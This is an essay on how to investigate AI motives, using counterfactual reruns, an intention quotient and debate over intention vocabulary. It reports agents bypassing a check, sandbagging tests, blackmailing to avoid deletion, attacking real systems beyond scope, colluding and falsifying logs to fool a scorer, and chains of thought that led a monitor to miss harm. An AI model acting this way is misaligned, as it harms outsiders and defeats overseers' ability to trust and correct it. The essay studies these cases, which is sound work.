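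The essay defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many contexts, and describes this as close to the intentional stance. Investigators mainly want to know whether a harmful action was a mistake, where the model didn't realise it was causing harm, or misalignment, where it knew the action went against what the user wanted and took it anyway.

The work has four steps:

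1. List the motives that could have led to the action, including dull ones such as misreading an instruction.
2. Work out what each motive predicts, especially where the predictions differ.
3. Check the predictions against the records of what the machine read, wrote and did.
4. Run the case again with one belief or incentive changed, and see whether the machine acts differently.

The fourth step is a changed-case test on a past event. The paper *Model Incrimination* studies six situations in which models behave suspiciously, and it likewise starts by generating hypotheses.

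### A model that avoided work

Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese language model, to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a small file. The check blocked the save because the library already contained many errors. The model could either fix them all first or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and often wrote remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

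The machine might have cheated to avoid work, or because it thought it wasn't supposed to touch the errors. Its rate of cheating fell smoothly as the researchers removed errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the situation to it from the outside, but it never did.

The researchers then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove of its cheating. They reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide the cheating, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors honestly. The essay concludes that the model was lazy but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment.

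It treats the second half of that conclusion with caution, because the model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover anything up. For similar reasons, it recommends giving more weight to a specific prediction that comes true than to one that fails, since the failure may only mean that the test was badly designed. The reasoning also has a gap, because a model can know that it is disobeying and see no need to hide it.

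### When a dull explanation fits better

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model's behaviour looked sinister until somebody investigated. In one, several models stopped sabotaging shutdown scripts once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In another, testers planted false and defamatory stories about Anthropic in the web pages that Claude Opus 4.5 was searching, and the model made up different search results, which looked like lying to protect the company. The model had mistaken the stories for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks.

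The model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that its developers would not deploy a model that scored too well. It often interpreted the passage about deployment as an instruction to do badly, which makes sense for a model whose training tasks rarely included irrelevant documents. So it may not have been trying to get deployed.

In another of the ten cases, researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking a set of practice problems and told it to improve another model's general ability at mathematics. It often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the other model's instructions, which looked like cheating to raise the score. When the researchers made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, because a model bent on cheating would have had no reason to stop.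 But a cheating model might also have stopped, because having to write the note may have made it expect somebody to check.

Sometimes an investigation explains most of a behaviour but not all of it. The essay cites experiments by Hopman and colleagues on why models blackmail people who threaten to delete them. One sentence in the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that sentence cut Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%, so something else must account for the remaining 18%.

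These ten cases show that investigators can't infer a bad motive from a bad action. The cases were chosen for the essay to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often suspicious behaviour is innocent.

Investigators can also settle for an innocent explanation too early. Edits that made the arithmetic test less confusing stopped OpenAI's o3 from underperforming, as they had with DeepSeek R1. But researchers who had varied the test much more widely found that o3 still underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or lead developers to remove its knowledge, even under several prompts that never mentioned deployment. Under the same prompts, it did not significantly underperform when a high score had unrelated consequences. Confusion about the instructions doesn't easily explain that pattern. Almost any behaviour will disappear after some edit, so its disappearance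 is informative only if the edit changed the suspected cause and little else.

Such clean edits are hard to make. Changing one sentence may also change how realistic the situation seems. An edit may remove one hint but leave another that has the same effect. If two causes are each enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing, and an investigator may wrongly rule out both.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

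In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of computer-security tasks. In each task, an agent has to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks unintentionally have no such solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

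OpenAI first explained the attack as a search for the benchmark's answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

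Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting its flag.

Wanting to pass doesn't explain the attack by itself. An agent that wanted to pass and knew how OpenAI scored the test would have submitted its flag and stopped. If it instead expected the scorer to examine its methods, it had a reason to find out how the examination worked, so that it could fool the scorer. Many agents hoped to find the scorer's code, or records of earlier attempts, at Hugging Face.

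The records allow a comparison of several motives.

| Possible motive | What it predicts | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding answers | Less interest in Hugging Face once agents can produce the flags | Agents could produce the flags more than a day before the attack, and many were sure their task had no proper solution |
| Learning how the scorer works | Continued interest after that, and a search for anything about scoring | Agents looked for the scorer's code and ran risky experiments to learn how it worked |
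| Helping other agents | Sharing discoveries that don't help the agent's own score | Agents shared freely, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest |
| Following other agents' requests | Joining after receiving an assignment | Some agents joined this way, but most did not mention an assignment |

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or in other agents' records in 89. It found both in at least 86, so these figures can't show which mattered more. When the model had to pick a main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

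The figures support their conclusion, but OpenAI's first account could still hold for a sizeable minority. The two motives are also hard to separate. An agent that already has its flag may still want somebody else's solution to make its own work look legitimate. An agent may want records of earlier attempts for the solutions in them or for what they reveal about scoring. In all these cases, its further aim could be to get a passing score.

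Helping other agents is harder to explain as a way to pass. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves and did not seem to leave the work to others. Some ran experiments that, if they went wrong, would almost certainly make the agent running them fail. But many of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, because they had already seen their flag. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent that believes this gives up little by helping, so its help is weaker evidence of concern for others than it first appears. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, and they may have treated other agents' messages as instructions.

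To test the explanation directly, investigators would have to correct the false belief by convincing each agent that the scorer only compares flags, and then run the case again. If the agents had wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could pass, they should now submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. Agents that wanted genuine solutions, or wanted to help agents with other problems, might still attack.

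Nobody ran this test. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which Wijk and colleagues couldn't query because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The remaining 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Testing Sol would show how Sol responds, but the internal model might respond differently. The finding about motive therefore rests on the first three steps of the procedure.

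The agents' false belief about the scorer also doesn't make the attack a mistake in the essay's sense, because they often wrote that they were going beyond what the task allowed. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part or limited what they did, but ethical concerns rarely changed the agents' behaviour much. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

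The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. Agents that falsified records of their actions wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer. An investigator who tested for misalignment by looking for concealment from people, as in the Kimi K2 case, might therefore have cleared agents that knew they were breaking the rules.

### How good the July evidence is

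Wijk and colleagues had far more evidence than most investigators of a machine's behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The transcripts were too long for anyone to read them all.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way will contain few agents that read the messages and stayed out of the attack, so it can make a motive seem more widespread than it was. OpenAI later provided the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had joined in. To check how complete this collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and could attribute 99 to an agent in it. Parts of many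 transcripts were missing, so they estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified the record to make it look as if it had taken a different action. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no sign of more ambitious falsification, but they might have missed it if it had succeeded.

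The investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the material, and the models produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The models made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent described a harmful software change in innocent-sounding terms, and the model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. This bias matters especially for questions of motive, because an agent is likely to describe its own actions charitably.

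The analysis was also done by GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed. They could have reduced these problems by having a different company's model repeat the classification, or by asking a model to infer the motive from the agents' actions without reading their reasoning.

The evidence is strongest for what hundreds of agents did repeatedly, such as continuing to look for ways around the scorer after they could produce their flags. It is weaker for what proportion of agents had each motive, which depends on an AI model's reading of the agents' reasoning. The evidence covers mainly July 7 to July 13, so it can't show how training produced these motives or whether the same agents would have done something worse.

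### Rerunning Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had to correct its first account of what its models had been doing. In 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and the models could reach the internet. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that the models had repeatedly written this in their chains of thought.

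Anthropic withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation, in which its researchers went back to particular moments in the transcripts, edited the information given to the model, and let it continue from there many times. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems then installed. The researchers reran the model from the point just before it committed to this plan, with and without added signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. If it had been going ahead only because it thought nothing was real, the added signs should have made it stop more often.

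The difference affected the model's behavior in one condition, when the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine it was using was live on the public internet. The model then never continued by the same route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

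Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network. The researchers tested whether the model's behaviour depended on the target being real or on having permission.

| Information added | Reruns in which the model acted on the company's system |
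|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. This is good evidence that the model's assumption about permission affected what it did. The notice is more informative than the operator's note, because a model that follows orders would obey the note whatever it had previously assumed.

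A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, attacked an unrelated organisation and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When the researchers restarted it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. With a made-up company name in place of the real one, it never stopped. The real name therefore made a difference, but stopping was still unlikely. A single transcript can record unlikely behaviour, so this one was weak evidence that the model reliably stops when it discovers that people could be harmed.

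The researchers also changed an incentive. They reran the exercise from the point where the research model discovered that its assigned target had gone offline, but gave it a command that would end the exercise without penalty. In every rerun, the model used the command within four turns. In the original exercise, it had no such option and searched the internet for its target. This suggests that it attacked outsiders to finish the task and had no separate aim of breaking into things.

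Reruns of this kind start in the middle of a transcript, so the model reads a long history of its own actions and may continue in the same way just because of that history. In one test, researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the limits of its task. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

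To avoid this problem, Anthropic built new exercises that began from nothing, with an AI model controlling the simulated surroundings. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Models that did harm wrote that at least part of their surroundings was fake, and unlike in the real incidents, they were right. The exercises therefore can't distinguish a model that would stop if people were really at risk from one that assumes a simulation whenever that is convenient. The AI model running the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it would happen in ordinary use.

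Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more prone to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. This result makes it more plausible that rewarding cheating in training can lead to such attacks. It isn't evidence about what OpenAI's model was aiming at, because a different model in a simpler situation may do the same thing for other reasons.

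### How far a chain of thought reveals a motive

A chain of thought is often the best place to find hypotheses. Someone who only watched Claude Opus 4.5 make up search results would probably not have guessed that it thought it was resisting an attack. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a perfect device for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace its chain of thought, because investigators would still have to think of the right questions.

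A chain of thought is less dependable as evidence for a hypothesis. Mythos 5's transcript contained many signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed these signs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described about 1% of them that way. The model could recognise the signs, so its written belief that it was in a simulation did not simply reflect how the evidence looked to it.

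The model's answers also changed with the audience. When the researchers paused the run and asked whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged this 13% of the time, but 27% of the time if they told it that its answer was a private note. When it conceded that harm was possible and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or did less in only 7%. These answers can't all have been honest reports of one belief, but they don't prove that the model secretly knew the truth, because its beliefs could have shifted with each question.

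The researchers looked for such knowledge in the model's internal activity. One of their tools translates this activity into sentences. The model called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the translation indicated that the surroundings were real. But the translations sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards the result as only weakly suggestive.

In other cases, what a model writes clearly affects what it does. The researchers inserted a sentence into the research model's chain of thought at the point where it had recognised the real company. The model stopped in every rerun when the sentence stated that its target was real, in 14% of reruns when the sentence was neutral, and in none when it stated that the internet was a simulation. So the model's written reasoning was at least partly guiding its actions. Investigators have to test this for each model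 and situation, because more accurate statements about the surroundings barely changed what Mythos 5 did.

Whether a model had a reason to write something misleading also matters. The July agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the contents of their chains of thought. If so, the agents had little incentive to shape their reasoning for the scorer, which makes their admissions more credible. An admission of rule-breaking is also stronger evidence than an innocent explanation, since a model looking for excuses would be more likely to write the innocent one.

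A persuasive chain of thought can mislead other machines as well as people. Anthropic's automatic monitor, which checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's references to a simulation led it to classify the behaviour as permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor detected harm only when it could see the chain of thought. An investigator should therefore examine the actions both with and without the reasoning, and find out why the results differ.

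### The intention quotient

All these methods require someone to weigh many pieces of evidence. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba et al., 2023) proposes a calculation for cases where investigators can list a machine's possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the results. A computer can then work out how likely a harmful event would have been under any policy the machine could have followed.

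Suppose a delivery robot has knocked someone over in a corridor. The policy that was best for causing a collision would have succeeded with probability 0.8. The worst policy for causing one, which is also the most careful way to drive, would still have led to a collision with probability 0.1, perhaps because the floor was wet. Under the policy that the robot actually followed, the probability was 0.7. The calculation produces two numbers:

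scope of agency = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

intention quotient = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.86

The scope of agency is how much the robot's choices could have changed the probability of the harm. The intention quotient places its actual policy on a scale from 0, for the policy least likely to cause the harm, to 1, for the policy most likely to cause it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a high quotient as evidence of intention only if the scope is also high. If the probability of a collision could range only from 0.68 to 0.72, depending on the policy, and was 0.715 under the robot's actual policy, the quotient would be about 0.88. But the scope would be only 0.04, so the robot could have done very little to prevent the collision.

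Even with a large scope, a high quotient doesn't prove that the robot was trying to hit anyone, because it may have been trying to deliver its parcel quickly. If the person was standing on the shortest route, driving fast along it would be almost as likely to cause a collision as aiming at the person. The quotient would still be 0.86, but the collision would be a side effect of driving fast to deliver the parcel.

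An investigator can separate these explanations by recalculating the quotient for a similar situation in which the person stands in a side corridor. Suppose a robot that went after the person would still hit them with probability 0.8, and one that stayed away never would. If the actual robot keeps to its usual route and hits the person with probability 0.04, its quotient falls to 0.05. If it turns into the side corridor and its quotient stays near 0.86, hurry no longer explains its behaviour. Cano Córdoba and colleagues use such altered scenarios to make their assessments more reliable, and in a case study they distinguish intentional traffic collisions from accidental ones.

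The result also depends on what information the investigator assumes the robot had. If its camera had failed, she should compare its policy only with policies available to a robot that couldn't see. Otherwise she may treat a failure to brake as a choice. A low quotient also doesn't rule out that the robot was trying to hit someone, because it may have pursued that aim badly.

The calculation is much better suited to a robot in a corridor than to the July incident. Nobody could list everything that 1,200 agents might have done over five days, or estimate how likely each course of action was to end in a break-in.

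## Which intention words a description of a machine may use

Most of the words for describing a machine's aims come from talk about people, and the same log might fit several of them. For example, a writer could say that an agent looked for a file, wanted it or was desperate to get it. A writer may use an intention word for a machine if the word adds a checkable prediction that a plainer word does not.

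A word is plainer if it commits the writer to less. "Opened the file" is plainer than "sought the file", because an agent can open a file by accident, whereas an agent seeking one should look elsewhere if the first place is empty. To test a word, the investigator replaces it with the plainest wording that fits the log and writes down what readers would expect from the original but not from the replacement. She then checks those expectations against further evidence, such as transcripts she hasn't read or a rerun with one thing changed. If she has no way to check them, she keeps the plainer wording.

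An intention word can add a clear prediction and still be wrong. "The agent was hiding from its supervisors" adds a clear prediction, so it can go on a list of hypotheses, but it belongs in the findings only if the prediction has held up. A description can also attribute the right aim to a machine and still contain intention words that add no clear prediction.

### Seven words for the July agents

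On 29 August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, which retold the Hugging Face incident in "plain English". It spread widely and intensified an argument about whether people should use intention words to describe software. The records of the incident are detailed enough to test whether several of those words fit.

| Word | Plainer wording | What the word adds |
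|---|---|---|
| sought information about the scorer | opened files about the scorer | An agent that can't get the information from one source will try another |
| believed the scorer would check its methods | wrote that the scorer would check | Correcting the mistake will change many different actions |
| planned to swap the test program | did several things in a row | It will take steps that are useless without later ones, and replace a step that fails |
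| deceived the scorer | left false entries in the log | The false entries will be where it expects the scorer to look |
| was excited to find the message board | stopped other work to read the board | Nothing that anyone has stated |
| sacrificed itself | ran an experiment that could spoil its own result | It will agree when other agents gain a lot and refuse when they gain little |
| died | stopped running | Nobody can continue the run, which is usually false |

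The word "sought" is easy to justify. Cotra, one of the investigators, explained in Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* that agents read the paper describing the benchmark, studied versions of its scorer on GitHub, and rigged their answer files to send a report on any program that opened them. These actions have little in common except that each could reveal how the scorer worked, and Bennett required this kind of unity before explaining behaviour by a want.

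"Believed" also passes, because it predicts differences between agents. Those that had already seen the flag called themselves "poisoned". They expected the scorer to look for the flag's first appearance in the transcript and reject it, so they tried to alter existing transcripts. Agents that hadn't yet seen the flag could still concentrate on staging a solution that would look legitimate. For Claude Mythos 5, "wrote that" was better wording than "believed", which would have misled readers. The model wrote that its target was simulated, but it went ahead about as often when it had signs that the target was real.

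Whether a description may use "planned" depends on the action. Going to the message board may have been little more than a habit, since agents had used the same software to exchange messages during training. The word fits the swapping of the test program better, because that took several steps and the first was useless without the last. Agents rewrote the programs they were supposed to attack so that the attack would work, put the altered copies in a shared store, and then looked for a way to make the test system reload from it. Cotra pointed out that training can't have rewarded the whole scheme directly, because nothing like it had happened during training.

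"Deceived" needs more care, because it also means that the deception worked. The agents forged the part of the record they expected OpenAI's scorer to examine, but the scorer only compared flags, so the evidence supports no more than "tried to deceive the scorer". "Deceived its supervisors" would predict that the agents tried to hide from people, and the investigators found few signs that they did.

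An older story shows how instructions can weaken the case for both "planned" and "deceived". In 2023 GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to help it past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told this story as evidence that AI can manipulate people. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* points out that researchers had told the model to hire someone through TaskRabbit and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. Saying that the model "planned" therefore adds little to saying that it followed instructions.

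The excuse itself is harder to dismiss. Nautilus attributes it to the model producing likely text, since the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with impaired vision. But OpenAI's report on GPT-4 records that the model, when prompted to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. An experimenter could test the two explanations by having the worker say she is happy to work for robots. A model that lied to get help would no longer need to, but one just playing Mary Brown would probably lie anyway.

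Patel wrote that the agents became "giddy with excitement" when they found the board, and quoted one that had written "OH MY GOD!" The quotation shows what the agent wrote. If the agent also stopped its other work, a writer can report that without mentioning excitement.

A measurement inside the model could change this. *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* (Fernando, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding that a representation of fear in Claude became more active as prompts mentioned larger doses of Tylenol. Such representations can help researchers predict harmful actions. Fernando compares them to representations of food, which become active when someone asks about Paris but don't mean that the model is hungry. If researchers had found a representation of excitement in the July agents and shown that it preceded riskier actions, the rule would allow "a representation of excitement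 became active", but "was excited" would still suggest a feeling that nobody had measured.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that we shouldn't set aside whether a machine is conscious or really wants anything, because the answer affects what the machine will do. If that is right, somebody should be able to say how its behaviour would differ. A description could then use "excited", at least as a hypothesis, and experimenters could look for the behaviour.

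"Sacrificed itself" makes two claims, and only one of them passes. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so a rigged answer file helped only the agents still running, and a badly rigged one could make the submitting agent fail. Agents weighed that risk against the benefit. The one that had started the scheme agreed to test a new way of cheating, then withdrew because it put the risk to its own result above 10% and expected to learn little. Another asked for two more hours on its own task, but went ahead after a coordinating agent wrote that the result would save hundreds of others. Cotra concluded that agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the rest but not for a small one.

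That supports "risked its own result to help the others" for agents that still had a chance of passing, but many that took part had little left to lose. Obedience could also explain what they did, since one agent reasoned that it should obey the collective. An experimenter could test whether agents were helping or obeying by keeping the coordinator's order the same and varying how much the others stood to gain. The word "itself" adds nothing in either case, because a run ended on submission whether or not the agent had helped anyone.

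The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice", but this doesn't settle whether it is accurate. The writer Venkatesh Rao compares them to Cutie, a robot in a story by Isaac Asimov. Cutie does its job on a space station correctly while insisting that it serves a Master. Its talk of the Master could be necessary to its behaviour and still be a false explanation of why the behaviour works. A writer can report that an agent wrote "sacrifice" before it acted, and even that the word influenced what it did, without describing the act as a sacrifice.

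Agents' words can also mean something different from what readers suppose. One message told an agent to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for a character's permanent death. The experiment could have shut down the agent's test program for good, which would have made its task impossible. So "permadeath" probably meant failing the task, and a journalist who translated it as "death" would have changed the meaning.

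"Died" is the weakest of the seven. On 12 July many transcripts broke off at about the same time, and the investigators couldn't find out why. "Stopped running" leaves open whether the cause was a crash, a shutdown or an exhausted budget. "Died" suggests that the run can't be continued, but anyone with the weights and a saved transcript can restart it, as Anthropic did hundreds of times with its own models.

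### The dispute over Patel's account

The argument about vocabulary began before Patel published. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reproduces many of the posts. On 28 August Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, answered a post in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had called the agents altruistic and self-sacrificing. She asked the field to stay scientifically, mathematically and philosophically rigorous, and to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide".

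Two days later Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints most of Seth's post. Seth objected to "giddy" and "died", but also to "discovered", "assumed" and "wanted". In his view agents don't assume, think or want things, but merely follow their code, as water runs downhill. He said the words matter because they distract from OpenAI's poor containment, risk leading people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

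Seth is right about "felt" and "died," but his second reason counts against other parts of his list. Patel wrote that the agents "naturally assumed" a competent scorer would check for cheating. Without that word or an equivalent, it is hard to explain why agents with a valid flag kept working for days. We can predict where water will go from the shape of the slope, but nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' code. Seth might answer that assuming and wanting require consciousness. The disagreement would then be about what the words mean, and "behaved as if it assumed" would lead to the same predictions in more words.

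These words are harder to avoid than their critics suggest. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) warns that "wanting" and "thinking" bring in assumptions about sentience, and notes that neither of the two investigation reports mentions "civilizations". Yet she writes in the same column that the agents "deceived their human overseers", which would lead readers to expect that the agents concealed more from people than the investigators found.

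*El peligro de la IA empieza en el lenguaje* (2026), from the Chilean outlet El Mostrador, tells a story in intentional language and then tries to translate it fully into computational language. In the first version, agents afraid of discovery become obsessed with covering up their cheating and attack a third party to protect their secret. In the second, an optimisation process has an incorrect model of its evaluator and spends resources securing something it has already secured. The second version is better, but it still attributes a belief and an aim. "An incorrect model of its evaluator" is a false belief about the scorer, and it supports the same prediction, that correcting the model would end the effort. The translation removes the fear and the obsession, which added no testable predictions.

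Some plain descriptions leave out too much. Marcus also quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who said the agents just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive. This is roughly accurate and explains how the agents could communicate, but it doesn't help predict what they would write or which of them would act on it.

Patel replied in an addendum that he saw no value in refusing the language of intention and collaboration when nobody could make sense of the behaviour without it. His argument is close to the rule and is a good defence of "wanted" and "assumed", but not of comparing a coordinating agent to Alexander the Great. The philosopher Raphaël Millière defended talk of beliefs and goals where it shortens the description of behaviour and supports conclusions about what the agents would have done in other circumstances, but he rejected dramatic metaphor. His conditions combine Dennett's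 account of real patterns with a changed-case test, so they and the rule will usually allow the same descriptions.

Shevlin, who like Kasirzadeh now works at Google DeepMind, warned of the opposite danger, that people who think of these systems as mere tools will imagine them to be more inert, passive and stupid than they are. The rule as stated permits intention words but doesn't require them, so a writer could follow it and still choose wording that hides what she knows. Leaving out "sought" is also a fault if the word implies a prediction that has come true and the reader needs it in order to anticipate the next incident.

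Goedecke (2026) goes further in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, recommending that we treat agents as broadly human-like. He argues that this view explains the hierarchy, the persuasion and the occasional refusals "out of the box", whereas someone who sees only a program needs a new theory for each. He adds that we say Amazon wants something without supposing the company has feelings.

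But treating the agents as human-like also leads to false predictions. Among 1,200 people, we would expect at least one to warn somebody, but no agent tried to. Patel admitted to Cotra that he had doubted such scenarios because he thought an AI wouldn't go to such lengths over a silly test, and that any conspiracy would collapse once one member reported it. He wrongly expected the agents to care about a test only as much as he would. Checking each intention word separately avoids assuming that the agents have every human trait.

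Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, makes a similar distinction between weak anthropomorphism, which borrows human terms to predict behaviour, and strong anthropomorphism, which treats the machine as human in every respect. He adopts the mathematician Timothy Gowers's definition of an AI's wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" it has as a result of training, rather than felt urges. English speakers already use "want" this way when they say that a cat scratching at the door wants in, or that a motor wants a tune-up.

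Gowers uses the definition in an argument about extinction, which Cheung writes as

P(doom) = P(*A* | *K*, *W*) · P(*K* | *W*) · P(*W*)

Here *W* stands for AI having wants, *K* for it wanting to kill people, and *A* for it having the means to do so. Gowers puts P(*W*) at "basically 100%", which is reasonable on his definition. That definition makes *W* easy to establish, so nearly all the uncertainty is in *K* and *A*. A reader who takes "wants" in its everyday sense may think that *W* already implies malice. Under the rule, *K* needs its own predictions, for example that an AI would harm people even when this didn't serve its other aims. If Gowers counts killing as a means, the prediction could instead be that an AI would harm people whenever they stood in its way.

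In September, *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike* (Metz, 2026) reported on an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, who called current systems "internally hollow" engines for completing sequences, designed to follow instructions and accomplish human goals. Anything a model does can be described as completing a sequence, so that description doesn't help predict its behavior. Describing a model as designed to follow instructions does predict that it will follow them, but the July agents broke their instructions.

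### Programs named after hopes, and apes that signed

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. These names described what the programmers hoped the code would do, and could lead programmers and readers to believe it already did. He suggested calling such a procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something.

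The same exercise works on the July agents, which sent one another messages headed "hold", "go" and "veto". Cotra said the investigators couldn't tell at first how much of this was functional and how much was play-acting. We can replace "veto" with G0034 and check whether agents that receive a G0034 stop what they were about to do. They mostly did, so a writer may say that one agent vetoed another's plan. In McDermott's time, programmers chose the flattering names, whereas language models supply their own because they learned from text in which people describe themselves.

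*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978, Koko's trainer was announcing that language was no longer unique to humans.

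The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded every interaction and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange, which Nim could have produced by signing almost at random until the fruit arrived. After Terrace published his results, the funding disappeared.

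Summerfield and colleagues blame four failings: hype, researchers with a strong interest in a positive result, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and the lack of any clear theory of what would count as language. The rule mainly addresses the last. "Washoe named the swan" adds a prediction to "Washoe signed *water* and *bird*". If she had made up a name, she should use both signs again for a swan on dry land. If she had only been listing what was in front of her, she should leave out *water* there. An anecdote can't show which she was doing.

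They find similar gaps in studies of scheming. In one, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers when a right one might reveal dangerous information, and reported that it "strategically" underperformed. We could predict as much by saying that the model followed an instruction to answer wrongly. "Scheming" can also combine several claims, namely that a system has goals people wouldn't want, pursues them without being told to, knows that people would object, and hides what it is doing. The July agents fit the first two well. They often wrote that they were breaking the rules, but hid what they were doing mainly from a scorer. A writer who called this scheming would need to state which of these claims she meant.

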